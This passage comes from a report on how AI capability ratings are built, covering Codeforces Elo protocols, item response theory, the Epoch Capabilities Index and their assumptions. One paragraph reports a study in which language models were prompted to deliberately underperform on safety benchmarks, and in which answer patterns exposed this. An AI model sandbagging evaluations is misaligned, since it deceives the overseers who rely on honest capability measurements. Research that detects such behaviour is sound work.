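| 2800 | 99% | 97% |
| 2400 | 91% | 76% |
| 2000 | 50% | 24% |
| 1600 | 9% | 3% |
| 1200 | 1% | 0.3% |
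| Expected number ahead | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A rating of 2000 is too low, because 2.5 people would be expected to finish ahead of the model. A rating of 2200 fits almost exactly. Second place would have given a rating of about 2615, and first place would have given no finite rating. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's rank instead of the number of people ahead. The rank is one higher, which makes a difference only near the top of the standings.

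Gaining one place changes a Codeforces rating far more at the top of a field than in the middle. In a field of 1,000 people all rated 2200, a contestant who finishes behind 495 people instead of 500 is rated about 3 points higher. Finishing behind 5 people instead of 10 raises the rating from 2998 to 3120, and finishing behind only one gives 3400. Real fields are more mixed, but ratings above 3000 still depend on results against a handful of people, so small scoring decisions can change them a lot.

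### OpenAI's simulated contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI rated an early version of its o3 model at 2724 on 12 contests from Division 1, the hardest of Codeforces' four divisions. For each problem, the model wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted the top ten. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests.

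For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, instead of a score based on o3's real solving time. This removes an advantage in speed, because a model can work on every problem at once. OpenAI estimated that with enough hardware, o3's real times would have produced a higher rating.

o3 could write 1,162 programs for a problem and submit the ten that a scoring function ranked highest, which no human contestant can do. On one problem rated 2300, only six of its programs were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct one first. During a contest, people also see only the results of preliminary tests, and may learn afterwards that their program failed the full tests. The model could keep trying until a program passed the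 full tests. OpenAI thought this made little difference, because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong.

Selecting programs raised the Codeforces rating of OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The rating was 1807 without special selection, 2092 after a filter removed programs that failed the public example tests, and 2214 with the full selection strategy. By the formula, the system with the full strategy should finish ahead of the system without it 91% of the time, although both use the same model. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that contestants are allowed. With 10,000 submissions, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

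OpenAI turned places into a rating using maximum likelihood, which picks the rating that makes the observed results most probable. For a single contest, this gives the same answer as matching the expected and actual numbers of people ahead of the model. With several contests the methods differ, because OpenAI fitted one rating to all of them with equal weight, while other developers average a separate rating from each. For example, if a model is rated 1100 in one contest and 3000 in another, and everyone in both fields is rated 2200, averaging gives 2050 and a joint fit gives 2197.

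OpenAI checked that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants from their results. This supports the formula, but it can't show that a rating means the same thing for a system that chooses among 1,162 programs as it does for a person.

### CodeElo and the official judge

Simulating a contest requires tests for every problem, but Codeforces does not release its full tests. CodeElo, a benchmark by Quan and colleagues, therefore submits the model's programs to Codeforces, where the site's judge runs the hidden tests and can handle problems with several correct answers. CodeElo then calculates the rating from the model's place in the contest, as in the example above.

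Submitting a model's programs to Codeforces removes one source of error, since a program that passes has met the same standard as a person's. But the contests are over, so the model has no real submission time and its speed still isn't measured. Penalties for failed attempts can be counted. Zheng, Dong and colleagues point out that the method is also hard to repeat on a large scale because Codeforces limits automated submissions.

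### Ratings from problem difficulty alone

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces and other contests, with difficulty ratings on the Codeforces scale. As with chess puzzles, a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. According to Codesota's leaderboard page for the benchmark, also titled *LiveCodeBench Pro*, each model's rating is a Bayesian estimate that combines its results with a prior assumption about its likely rating.

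*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) sets out this kind of estimate. For a model rated R, the Elo formula gives the chance π_i of solving problem i, with the problem's difficulty in place of an opponent's rating. The estimate is the R that maximises

Σ [y_i ln π_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i)] − (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y_i is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one. The sum measures how well R explains the results. The last term is the prior, which pulls R toward an assumed average μ, and pulls harder when the assumed spread σ is small.

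If the five people in the earlier example are replaced with five problems of the same ratings, and the model solves three, the estimate without the prior is again about 2200. It doesn't depend on which three the model solves, because only the number of successes affects it. With a prior average of 1500 and a spread of 500, the estimate falls to about 2048.

The prior matters most when a model solves every problem. If it solves all five, its estimated rating is 2692 when the prior has a spread of 500 and 3010 when the spread is 1000. Without a prior, there is no finite estimate. An evaluator who rates a very strong model this way needs to include enough problems the model can't solve, or the prior will largely determine the rating.

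This method ignores both speed and penalties for failed attempts. Human contestants solve the problems under time pressure, and the difficulty ratings reflect that. The method therefore rates slow models generously and gives fast ones no credit for finishing early.

The method also assumes that problems that are harder for people are harder for models, but OpenAI's results for o3 include exceptions. On one problem rated 1700, only 9 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct, while on another rated 2900, 690 were correct. A person rated 2724 should solve the first problem 99.7% of the time and the second 27% of the time.

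OpenAI's o4-mini-high was rated 2116 on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, but its results don't fit that rating well. It solved 83.1% of problems rated up to 2000, which implies a rating of at most about 2280. It also solved 53.5% of those rated between 2000 and 3000, which implies about 2540 if their difficulties are evenly spread. Its rating also varied by topic. It was around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and above grandmaster level (2400) on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure). Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that people's ratings varied less between topics.

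The paper compares the 2116 rating, measured without tools, with reported ratings above 2700 for o3 and o4-mini-high when they had tools such as a terminal and web search. It concludes that tools contribute much of the models' high performance. Tools probably help, but the comparison can't show how much. If the higher ratings came from a protocol like OpenAI's for o3, the ten selected submissions would account for part of the gap.

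### "When Elo Lies"

*When Elo Lies* measures how much some of these choices can change a rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues collected 260 problems from 37 contests from February to September 2025 and tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each experiment used eight contests, two from each division.

The first experiment varied the order of submissions. Each model wrote three, six or nine programs per problem. In the best case, a correct program was submitted first, and in the worst case, all the incorrect programs were submitted before a correct one. The largest rating difference between the two cases was 394 points, for Qwen3-235B in one Division 2 contest. Typical differences may be much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference rose from 17 to 70 points as the number of programs increased. No fair protocol would use the best case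 every time, since that requires knowing in advance which program is correct.

The choice of division had a larger effect on ratings. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, the easiest division, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 averaged 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4.

The formula already takes the strength of the field into account, so a model that failed in the same way as people should get similar ratings in every division. The models probably lose so much in easy contests because strong contestants solve almost everything there. A model that misses one easy problem, or makes several failed attempts before solving it, can fall behind many much weaker contestants. This experiment placed all of a model's failed attempts before its correct one, which makes the penalty for them as large as possible. Speed also matters more when many people solve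 the same problems, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues do not say what submission times they gave the models.

Hard contests also distort ratings, because the rating of a model that solves nothing depends on how many people entered. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 over the two Division 1 contests, with a standard deviation of 1,352, so its two ratings must have been about 1098 and 3010. DeepSeek v3.1 also had a rating of exactly 1098 in one of the two contests, which suggests that both models solved nothing there. If so, 1098 is what the formula gives for last place in that contest. In a field of 1,000 people rated 2200, a model with only two people behind it would be rated 1121. In a field of 5,000, also with two people behind it, it would be rated about 840. Neither rating is a good measure of the model's skill, but an average over contests includes it like any other result.

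The third experiment ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek v3.1's average rose from 1365 in the first run to 1580 in the third. Kimi K2's averages varied much less, staying between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points. That change moves an eight-contest average by 168 points and would move a fourteen-contest average by 96.

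These results come from only two contests per division, so one unusual contest can account for much of a difference between divisions. DeepSeek v3.1's ratings, for example, differed by 344 points between the two Division 2 contests. The headline figures are also the largest differences found, so they are not estimates of the typical difference.

Weak tests could also inflate the ratings by letting wrong programs pass. A language model wrote most of the 13,691 test inputs, although official solutions supplied the correct outputs. For problems with several valid answers, another model wrote the checking program. Zheng, Dong and colleagues excluded 111 problems that they could not check reliably.

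Leaving out problems that are hard to grade may give a model a higher rating than complete contests would. OpenAI excluded one contest because it included an interactive problem, and o4-mini-high did badly on problems of that type. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its model was weak on interactive problems and on constructive ones, which ask for any object with certain properties and so often have many valid answers.

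*When Elo Lies* also notes that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later reported 1530 for the same version. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but a change of division or a different submission procedure could produce the 499-point gap. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gives R1 a third rating, 1442. A forecaster who used the 2029 rating for R1, but rated its successor under the protocol that produced 1530, would underestimate progress by about 500 points.

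### Ratings above 3000

Codeforces ratings reported in 2026 are much higher, and they still come from different protocols.

| System | Rating | Problems | Attempts | Treatment of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, early version (2025) | 2724 | 12 Division 1 contests | Ten, selected from 1,162 | Median human score |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 3206 | 14 Division 1 contests | Ten, drawn at random from 32 | Median human score |
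| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 222 problems rated above 1500 | One | Not stated |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes in detail how DeepSeek rated its model on 14 Codeforces contests, which ran from May to November 2025 and had 114 problems. For each problem, DeepSeek generated 32 programs, drew ten at random and submitted them in random order to be judged on tests written by experts. It used OpenAI's rule for speed and penalties. It then calculated the expected rating for each contest over all possible draws and orders, and averaged the 14 results. This method deals well with submission order and reduces the effect of luck in any one program, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 14 contests.

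The same report shows that a model's rating depends on its reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was rated 2919 on its high setting and 3206 on its maximum setting. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 2816 to 3052. Both models would therefore meet a capability threshold of 3000 on the maximum setting but not on the high setting, so a rule based on such a threshold has to specify the reasoning effort.

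Gemini 3 Deep Think's 3455 is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind used contests from April to October 2025, took difficulty ratings from the third-party site clist.by, and kept only problems rated above 1500. It gave the model a single attempt at each, which is stricter than allowing ten. But the excluded easier problems are the ones where an occasional odd failure would lower the model's place the most. The contests are also incomplete without them, so finding a place in the standings would require an assumption about the missing problems. Google DeepMind does not say whether it calculated the rating from places or from problem difficulties.

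Deep Think and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are both clearly very strong at contest problems, but the protocols behind their ratings differ too much to establish which is stronger. On a single scale, Deep Think's 249-point lead would imply an 81% chance of finishing ahead, but these ratings do not support that prediction. DeepSeek's own list, which also puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052, is a better basis for comparing models, although it too uses different effort settings.

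Live competition avoids many of these choices. At the 2026 informatics olympiad, the developers of the Nemotron system that Ginsburg described could not pick the problems afterwards or decide how to count speed. Luck still affected the result. In later runs with the team's standard method, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The average score would also have beaten the best human score of 498.3, but the lowest would not have.

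### What to publish with a rating

A reader needs the following facts to interpret a model's Codeforces rating or compare it with another:

- The contests, their dates and divisions, and any problems left out, with the reason.
- The number of programs generated per problem, how many the developer submitted, and how it chose and ordered them.
- The scoring rules for speed and failed attempts.
- The model version, reasoning effort and tools, including any access to the internet.
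- The source of the tests, and whether Codeforces' own judge ran them.
- The calculation: from places or from problem difficulties, by averaging contests or fitting them together, and with what prior if there was one.
- The number of complete runs, and the spread of ratings between runs and between contests.

The most useful addition is a table of results for each problem. OpenAI published one for o3, with the number of correct programs out of 1,162 and the number of failed submissions. Others can use such a table to estimate, without rerunning the model, how it would have done with one attempt instead of ten, or with random selection instead of a scoring function.

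## How item response theory estimates ability and difficulty

A table showing which systems solved which problems holds more information than any rating calculated from it. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for such tables. The models relate the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question or task, called an item, and can estimate both together. Admissions tests such as the GRE use IRT, as Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

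### Questions as opponents

The simplest IRT model carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% for two units and 95% for three.

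The Rasch model is the Elo formula with the question in the opponent's place, as in puzzle ratings, and only the units differ. The Rasch unit, called a logit, is a step of one in the natural logarithm of the odds. It equals about 174 Elo points, since 10^(x/400) equals e^(x/173.7). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, likewise describes the Bradley-Terry model as the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the question.

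Item response theory cannot compare two questions directly. Its only evidence about question difficulty and test-taker ability is how test-takers answered the questions they attempted.

### One ability from five answers

Suppose a system attempts five questions with known difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits. It gets the three easiest right and the two hardest wrong. As with the Codeforces ratings, the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, three.

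| Difficulty | Answer | Chance if θ = 0 | Chance if θ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Right | 88% | 93% |
| −1 | Right | 73% | 83% |
| 0 | Right | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | Wrong | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | Wrong | 12% | 20% |
| Expected number right | | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The calculation starts with a guess of θ = 0. At that ability, the expected number of correct answers is 2.5, which is 0.5 below the actual 3. If P is the chance of success on a question, a small increase in ability raises that chance at a rate of P(1 − P) per logit. Across the five questions, the expected number therefore rises by about 0.85 per logit. Dividing 0.5 by 0.85 gives a step of 0.59 logits. At θ = 0.59 the expected number is 3.0, so the calculation can stop. This step is Elo's update rule with the constant K calculated from the data, and here K would be 204 Elo points.

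At the new estimate, the same sum is 0.83. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that sum, or 1.1 logits (190 Elo points). A 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.7 logits, which is wider than the range of difficulties on the test.

Asking more questions narrows the interval. It narrows fastest when the system has an even chance of answering each question correctly, just as evenly matched games are the most informative in chess. A hundred such questions give a standard error of 0.2 logits, and 400 give 0.1. If the system has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, a hundred questions give a standard error of 0.46. Adaptive tests therefore choose each question so that its difficulty is close to the current estimate of ability.

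The calculation treats the answers as independent once ability is known. If ten questions concern the same passage, a system that misreads the passage may fail them all, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Discrimination and guessing

Since only the number of correct answers counts under the Rasch model, a system that missed the two easiest questions and solved the three hardest would also get 0.59. That seems odd, and it depends on the assumption that all questions separate strong from weak systems equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

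P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new number, a, is the question's discrimination. A system one logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly when a is 1, 88% when a is 2 and 62% when a is 0.5. Answers to highly discriminating questions get more weight. If the two hardest questions in the example have a discrimination of 2 and the others 1, the system that solved the three easiest gets an ability estimate of 0.50 and the one that solved the three hardest gets 1.66.

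A system can also guess. On a question with four options, even a very weak one should be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model therefore starts the curve at a floor c instead of zero:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a guessing floor of 25%, a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Guessing also makes the answers less informative. When ability equals difficulty, the question adds 0.15 to the sum used to calculate the standard error, compared with 0.25 without guessing.

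A four-parameter version adds a ceiling below 100% on the probability of a correct answer, for questions that even the most capable systems sometimes get wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses this version in an unusual way, described below.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance. One common method starts with rough guesses, updates every system's ability while holding the question estimates fixed, then updates the question estimates while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use such a method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and warn that it may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

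### Different tests, one scale

Suppose one system scores 80% on an easy test whose questions all have a difficulty of −1, and another scores 40% on a hard test whose questions all have a difficulty of 1. Under the Rasch model, their estimated abilities are 0.39 and 0.59, so the second system ranks slightly higher despite scoring half as much.

If each test has 100 questions, the standard errors are 0.25 and 0.20, and the standard error of the difference is 0.32, so the 0.21-logit lead could easily be due to chance. Raw percentages from different tests would not have supported either conclusion.

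The comparison requires the two tests' difficulties to be on one scale. Only systems that took both tests can link the two, just as only members who played in both places could link the chess club's ratings to the server's.

Under the Rasch model, the comparison between two systems does not depend on the choice of questions. The first system's odds of success divided by the second's equal e^(θ₁ − θ₂) on every question, because the question's difficulty cancels. A lead of one logit multiplies the odds by 2.72 on easy and hard questions alike. The Stanford AIMS Lab stresses that this holds only if the data follow the model.

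### Catching answers that do not fit

An IRT model assigns a probability to each pattern of right and wrong answers, so it can be used to detect strange patterns that an average score hides. In the five-question example, a system with an ability of 0.59 has a 24% chance of getting only the three easiest questions right and a 0.06% chance of getting only the three hardest right. Both results give the same Rasch estimate, but the second suggests that something is wrong with the system, the questions or the model.

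Rivera and colleagues tried this on 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from safety benchmarks. They prompted some models to deliberately underperform. When a model underperformed only on certain kinds of question, its pattern of answers revealed this in 90% of runs, with false alarms in 10% of honest runs. If a model underperformed on every kind of question, it looked like an ordinary model with a different ability, and the researchers needed its past results to detect the underperformance.

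Misfit can also expose bad questions. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to nearly 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. For each item that remained after filtering, they fitted one curve on which very able models always match the answer key and another on which they never do. If the second curve fits better, agreement with the key falls as ability rises, and the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled.

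That figure is less independent than it looks, because strong models were used both to flag suspect items and for most of the confirmation. GPT-5.4 judged whether an item was mislabelled by weighing the opinions of several strong models. Stanford AIMS Lab describe a similar check, based on the Rasch model, in which human experts confirmed faults in up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions.

### What remains arbitrary

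The zero is as arbitrary as Elo's, since only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula. In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves each chance of success the same. Land and Bikel fix both by setting the average ability of their 114 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A unit on their scale is therefore one standard deviation of ability among those models, and adding fifty weak ones would change every model's number.

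### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of these ideas in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their formula is the two-parameter model with other letters:

score = σ(α(C − D))

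Here σ is the logistic curve, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The items are whole benchmarks, and the left side is an average score instead of the chance of one correct answer. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12% on it, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%.

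The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The team estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Numbers such as 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 meant little to readers. The published index stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models sit at 130 and 150, with GPT-5 on its medium setting, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The conversion is

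ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The paper's 2.65 is for GPT-5 on its high setting, but it is adequate for a rough check. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 125, close to the 126.19 in Epoch AI's data on frontier models.

The two pinned models anchor the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius, but benchmark noise makes them less steady anchors. If noise makes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 look 10% smaller than it is, every other gap on the index comes out 11% too large. The pinned models appear to have no error because their values are fixed.

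Epoch AI repeats the fit with all the data each time new results arrive. It warns that values may therefore shift slightly even for models with no new scores, and that it may also revisit the anchors. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported an index value of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's frontier data give 162.48 and 161.71, and rounding can't account for the difference. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore give the date of the fit. The order of the two models is also uncertain, because the same data give Claude Fable 5 an interval from 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro one from 159 to 165.

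Using whole benchmarks as items is practical because developers often publish only the average score. But the results then depend partly on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same. They would prefer to work from individual questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation requires question-level data.

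The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate. If nearly every model scores close to zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

One number per model also leaves out specialisation. On average, the fit explained 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Many of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-engineering test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer whose models are strong at coding would gain on the index if Epoch added more coding benchmarks.

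### Where the intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If so, the index would be an interval scale, and a steeper line on a chart would mean faster progress.

A serious objection to this is that benchmarks supply percentages, and an assumed curve, called the link function, determines how many units of capability each step in percentage corresponds to. If three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark, the usual logistic curve gives different gaps in capability between them than other S-shaped curves do.

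| Link function | Gap from 50% to 90% | Gap from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Normal distribution | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Cauchy distribution | 3.08 | 28.74 |

The units differ from row to row, so numbers can only be compared within a row. If the models came out a year apart, the logistic curve would show progress speeding up by 9%, while the normal curve would show it slowing by 19%. Both curves are reasonable choices, and chess ratings use both. Few people use the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% very slowly, but results from one benchmark cannot rule it out.

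Having many benchmarks helps determine the distances between models only if the benchmarks' curves share a basic shape. The ECI fits each benchmark with a logistic curve that can be shifted and stretched but not otherwise changed. If each benchmark's curve could instead take any shape that rises with capability, three models rated 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be rated 1, 2 and 10. Adjusting every curve to match would leave the predicted scores identical, so the data would determine only the order of the models.

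The Rasch model gives a scale on which each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by the same amount for every question. But it requires all questions to discriminate equally well between stronger and weaker test-takers. Few real collections of questions meet this requirement, so an evaluator would have to discard many of them. The resulting scale measures success on the remaining questions. Someone with twice the odds of success on every question of a mathematics test isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics, and an extra logit need not represent a fixed amount of mathematical skill. Chess ratings largely avoid this problem because being good at chess mostly means winning games.

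The ECI falls between the two. Its slopes differ across benchmarks, so the same gap in capability can change the odds of a correct answer by different factors. With the paper's values, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplies the odds by 2.3 on WinoGrande and would multiply them by 67 on a benchmark five times as steep. The index still has definite intervals, but they depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same form of curve.

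### Can the data test the ruler?

The objection is right about what the ECI assumes, but intervals are not always a matter of convention. Stanford AIMS Lab explain that an interval scale is possible without the logistic curve, as long as the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, through some rising curve that all questions share. Nobody has to know the curve's shape in advance, and the data can show that no such curve exists.

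Take three models and three questions, with these success rates:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 55% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 65% | 85% |

The order of the models is C, A, B on every question, so a ranking is safe. Now look at the spacing. A does better on question 2 than B does on question 1. On an additive scale, A's lead over B must then exceed the extra difficulty of question 2 over question 1:

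θ_A − θ_B > b₂ − b₁

B does better on question 3 than C does on question 2, which gives

θ_B − θ_C > b₃ − b₂

Adding the two inequalities gives θ_A − θ_C > b₃ − b₁, so A should do better on question 3 than C does on question 1. But A scores 75% on question 3 and C scores 80% on question 1, so no assignment of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever the curve. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation.

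This test is hardly possible with people, because a person who has seen a question remembers it. An examiner therefore gets one answer per question and never observes the chance of success. An evaluator can, however, give a language model the same question hundreds of times in separate sessions. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from an 80% one at two standard errors would take about 560 attempts per cell, which is expensive for long tasks but feasible for short questions.

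Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an evaluator who deletes enough awkward questions can make almost any data pass, even noise. It also warns that a set of questions can pass because it cleanly measures one quantity, such as how much of the test a model has memorised. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this quantity is the one people care about, so that part of the objection stands.

They also accept that a model with separate slopes, such as the ECI's, fails this test by construction and has its intervals "by parametric stipulation". That seems slightly too harsh, because data can contradict what the stipulation implies. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. In log-odds, the second gap is twice the first. Under the formula, it must be twice the first on every other benchmark too. On a benchmark with twice the slope, where the middle model again scores 50%, the scores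 should be 12%, 50% and 98%. If the top model scored only 88% there, a single ECI-style scale would not fit.

With enough precise scores, checks like this could also help show which link function fits better. The logistic and normal curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%. Wrong answer keys affect scores near 100% the most, because they can make a perfect score impossible and flatten the curve for reasons unrelated to capability.

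Epoch AI limits its claim, saying that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. The index is good evidence that one model is generally more capable than another when the gap between their scores is well outside the margins of error. It is weaker evidence that a ten-point gain in 2026 reflects as much improvement as a ten-point gain in 2023, especially if the two measurements came from different benchmarks.

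### Few models, many questions

School examiners can calibrate a question on thousands of students, but AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists the sizes of many real result tables, including 48 models by 12,257 questions for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and 14 systems by 812 tasks for WebArena, which tests how well systems use websites.

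With many questions, we can estimate each model's ability precisely if the question difficulties are right. But the precision of each difficulty estimate depends on how many models answer the question. If 48 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.29 logits, or 50 Elo points. With 14 models, it is 0.53 logits. Real models vary in ability, so the standard error is larger for most questions.

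Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its result but does not add another test-taker, as Takayama and Shimizu explain. Closely related models also add less than their number suggests. Land and Bikel kept only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8 with one another.

Clustered abilities also cause problems. If half of 40 models have an ability of −2 and half have an ability of 2, the estimated difficulty of a question at 0 has a standard error of 0.49 logits, against 0.32 if all the models were near 0. Worse, the question has in effect only two data points, the success rate of each cluster. Nearly any rising curve can pass through two points, so you can't tell from the data whether the logistic shape is right.

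The broadest study of these problems is *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). It compared four estimation methods used in recent benchmark studies across 18,000 simulated conditions. Two of the methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are classical statistical methods or close to them. The third, variational inference, is a faster approximation, and the fourth is a neural network of the type introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The researchers took question properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three common IRT models. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true values and could measure how well each method recovered them.

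Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable model rankings and unreliable results about individual questions when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Their findings do not make IRT useless for AI, but they mean that a published ranking from a few dozen models needs evidence, such as a simulation with known answers, that the method works for that number of models and distribution of abilities.

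Recording the probability a model assigns to the correct option gives more information than recording only whether its answer was right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that adding models improved the estimates for questions more efficiently when the data included these probabilities than when they included only right-or-wrong results. However, many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and for models that reason before answering, there is no simple probability to use. When they combined two public sources of MMLU results, Takayama and Shimizu also found systematic shifts in ability between the sources' testing procedures, an effect that IRT does not remove.

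### Predicting unseen tasks

Another test of IRT is whether it predicts new results. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) introduced WILD, a dataset of answers from 65 language models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. The researchers fitted their model on 55 of the language models and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits. Each of the ten answered a few questions from some tasks, and the researchers predicted its scores on 112 other tasks.

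After 16 well-chosen questions, the average error was under 7 percentage points. By comparison, using 16 random questions to estimate a model's score on a single task would typically leave an error of about 10 points if the model scores around 50%. With 128 well-chosen questions, the average error fell below 6 points. When the method also accounted for how much text each question required, it reached the 7-point level with 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of 141,000.

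This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues. Errors in the estimates for single questions partly cancel when averaged over a whole task, so a fit can predict task scores well and still describe individual questions badly.

The tasks were also new only to the ten test models. The researchers knew the questions' difficulties because the other 55 models had already answered them. The splits were random, so the test models were of the same generation as the rest. The study supports using IRT to estimate missing scores for existing models, but gives much less support for using it to predict what a far more capable future system will do. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them.

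Krumdick and colleagues gave each language model one general ability and three further ones, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than the ordinary two-parameter model with its single ability number. Rivera and colleagues found three dimensions in their safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Some of the benchmarks ranked models in roughly opposite orders, because some reward refusing harmful requests and others reward answering harmless ones. An average over both kinds could give the same score to a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

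## Putting people and AI systems on one fitted scale

If a person and a language model have answered enough of the same questions, an item response model can estimate an ability for each of them on one scale. The calculation uses the same method for both and assigns each question a single difficulty, which has to hold for people and machines. If it doesn't, the fit still returns an ability for everyone, with no warning that the comparison is invalid.

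### One order of difficulty for everyone

Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. If question 2 is harder than question 1 for people, it must also be harder for AI systems, and by the same margin. The order of difficulty must match at a minimum, and the spacing must match too if the scale is to show how far ahead an AI system is. In models that give each question its own slope, which of two questions is harder can differ between strong and weak test-takers, but a person and an AI system of equal ability must still have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

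Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

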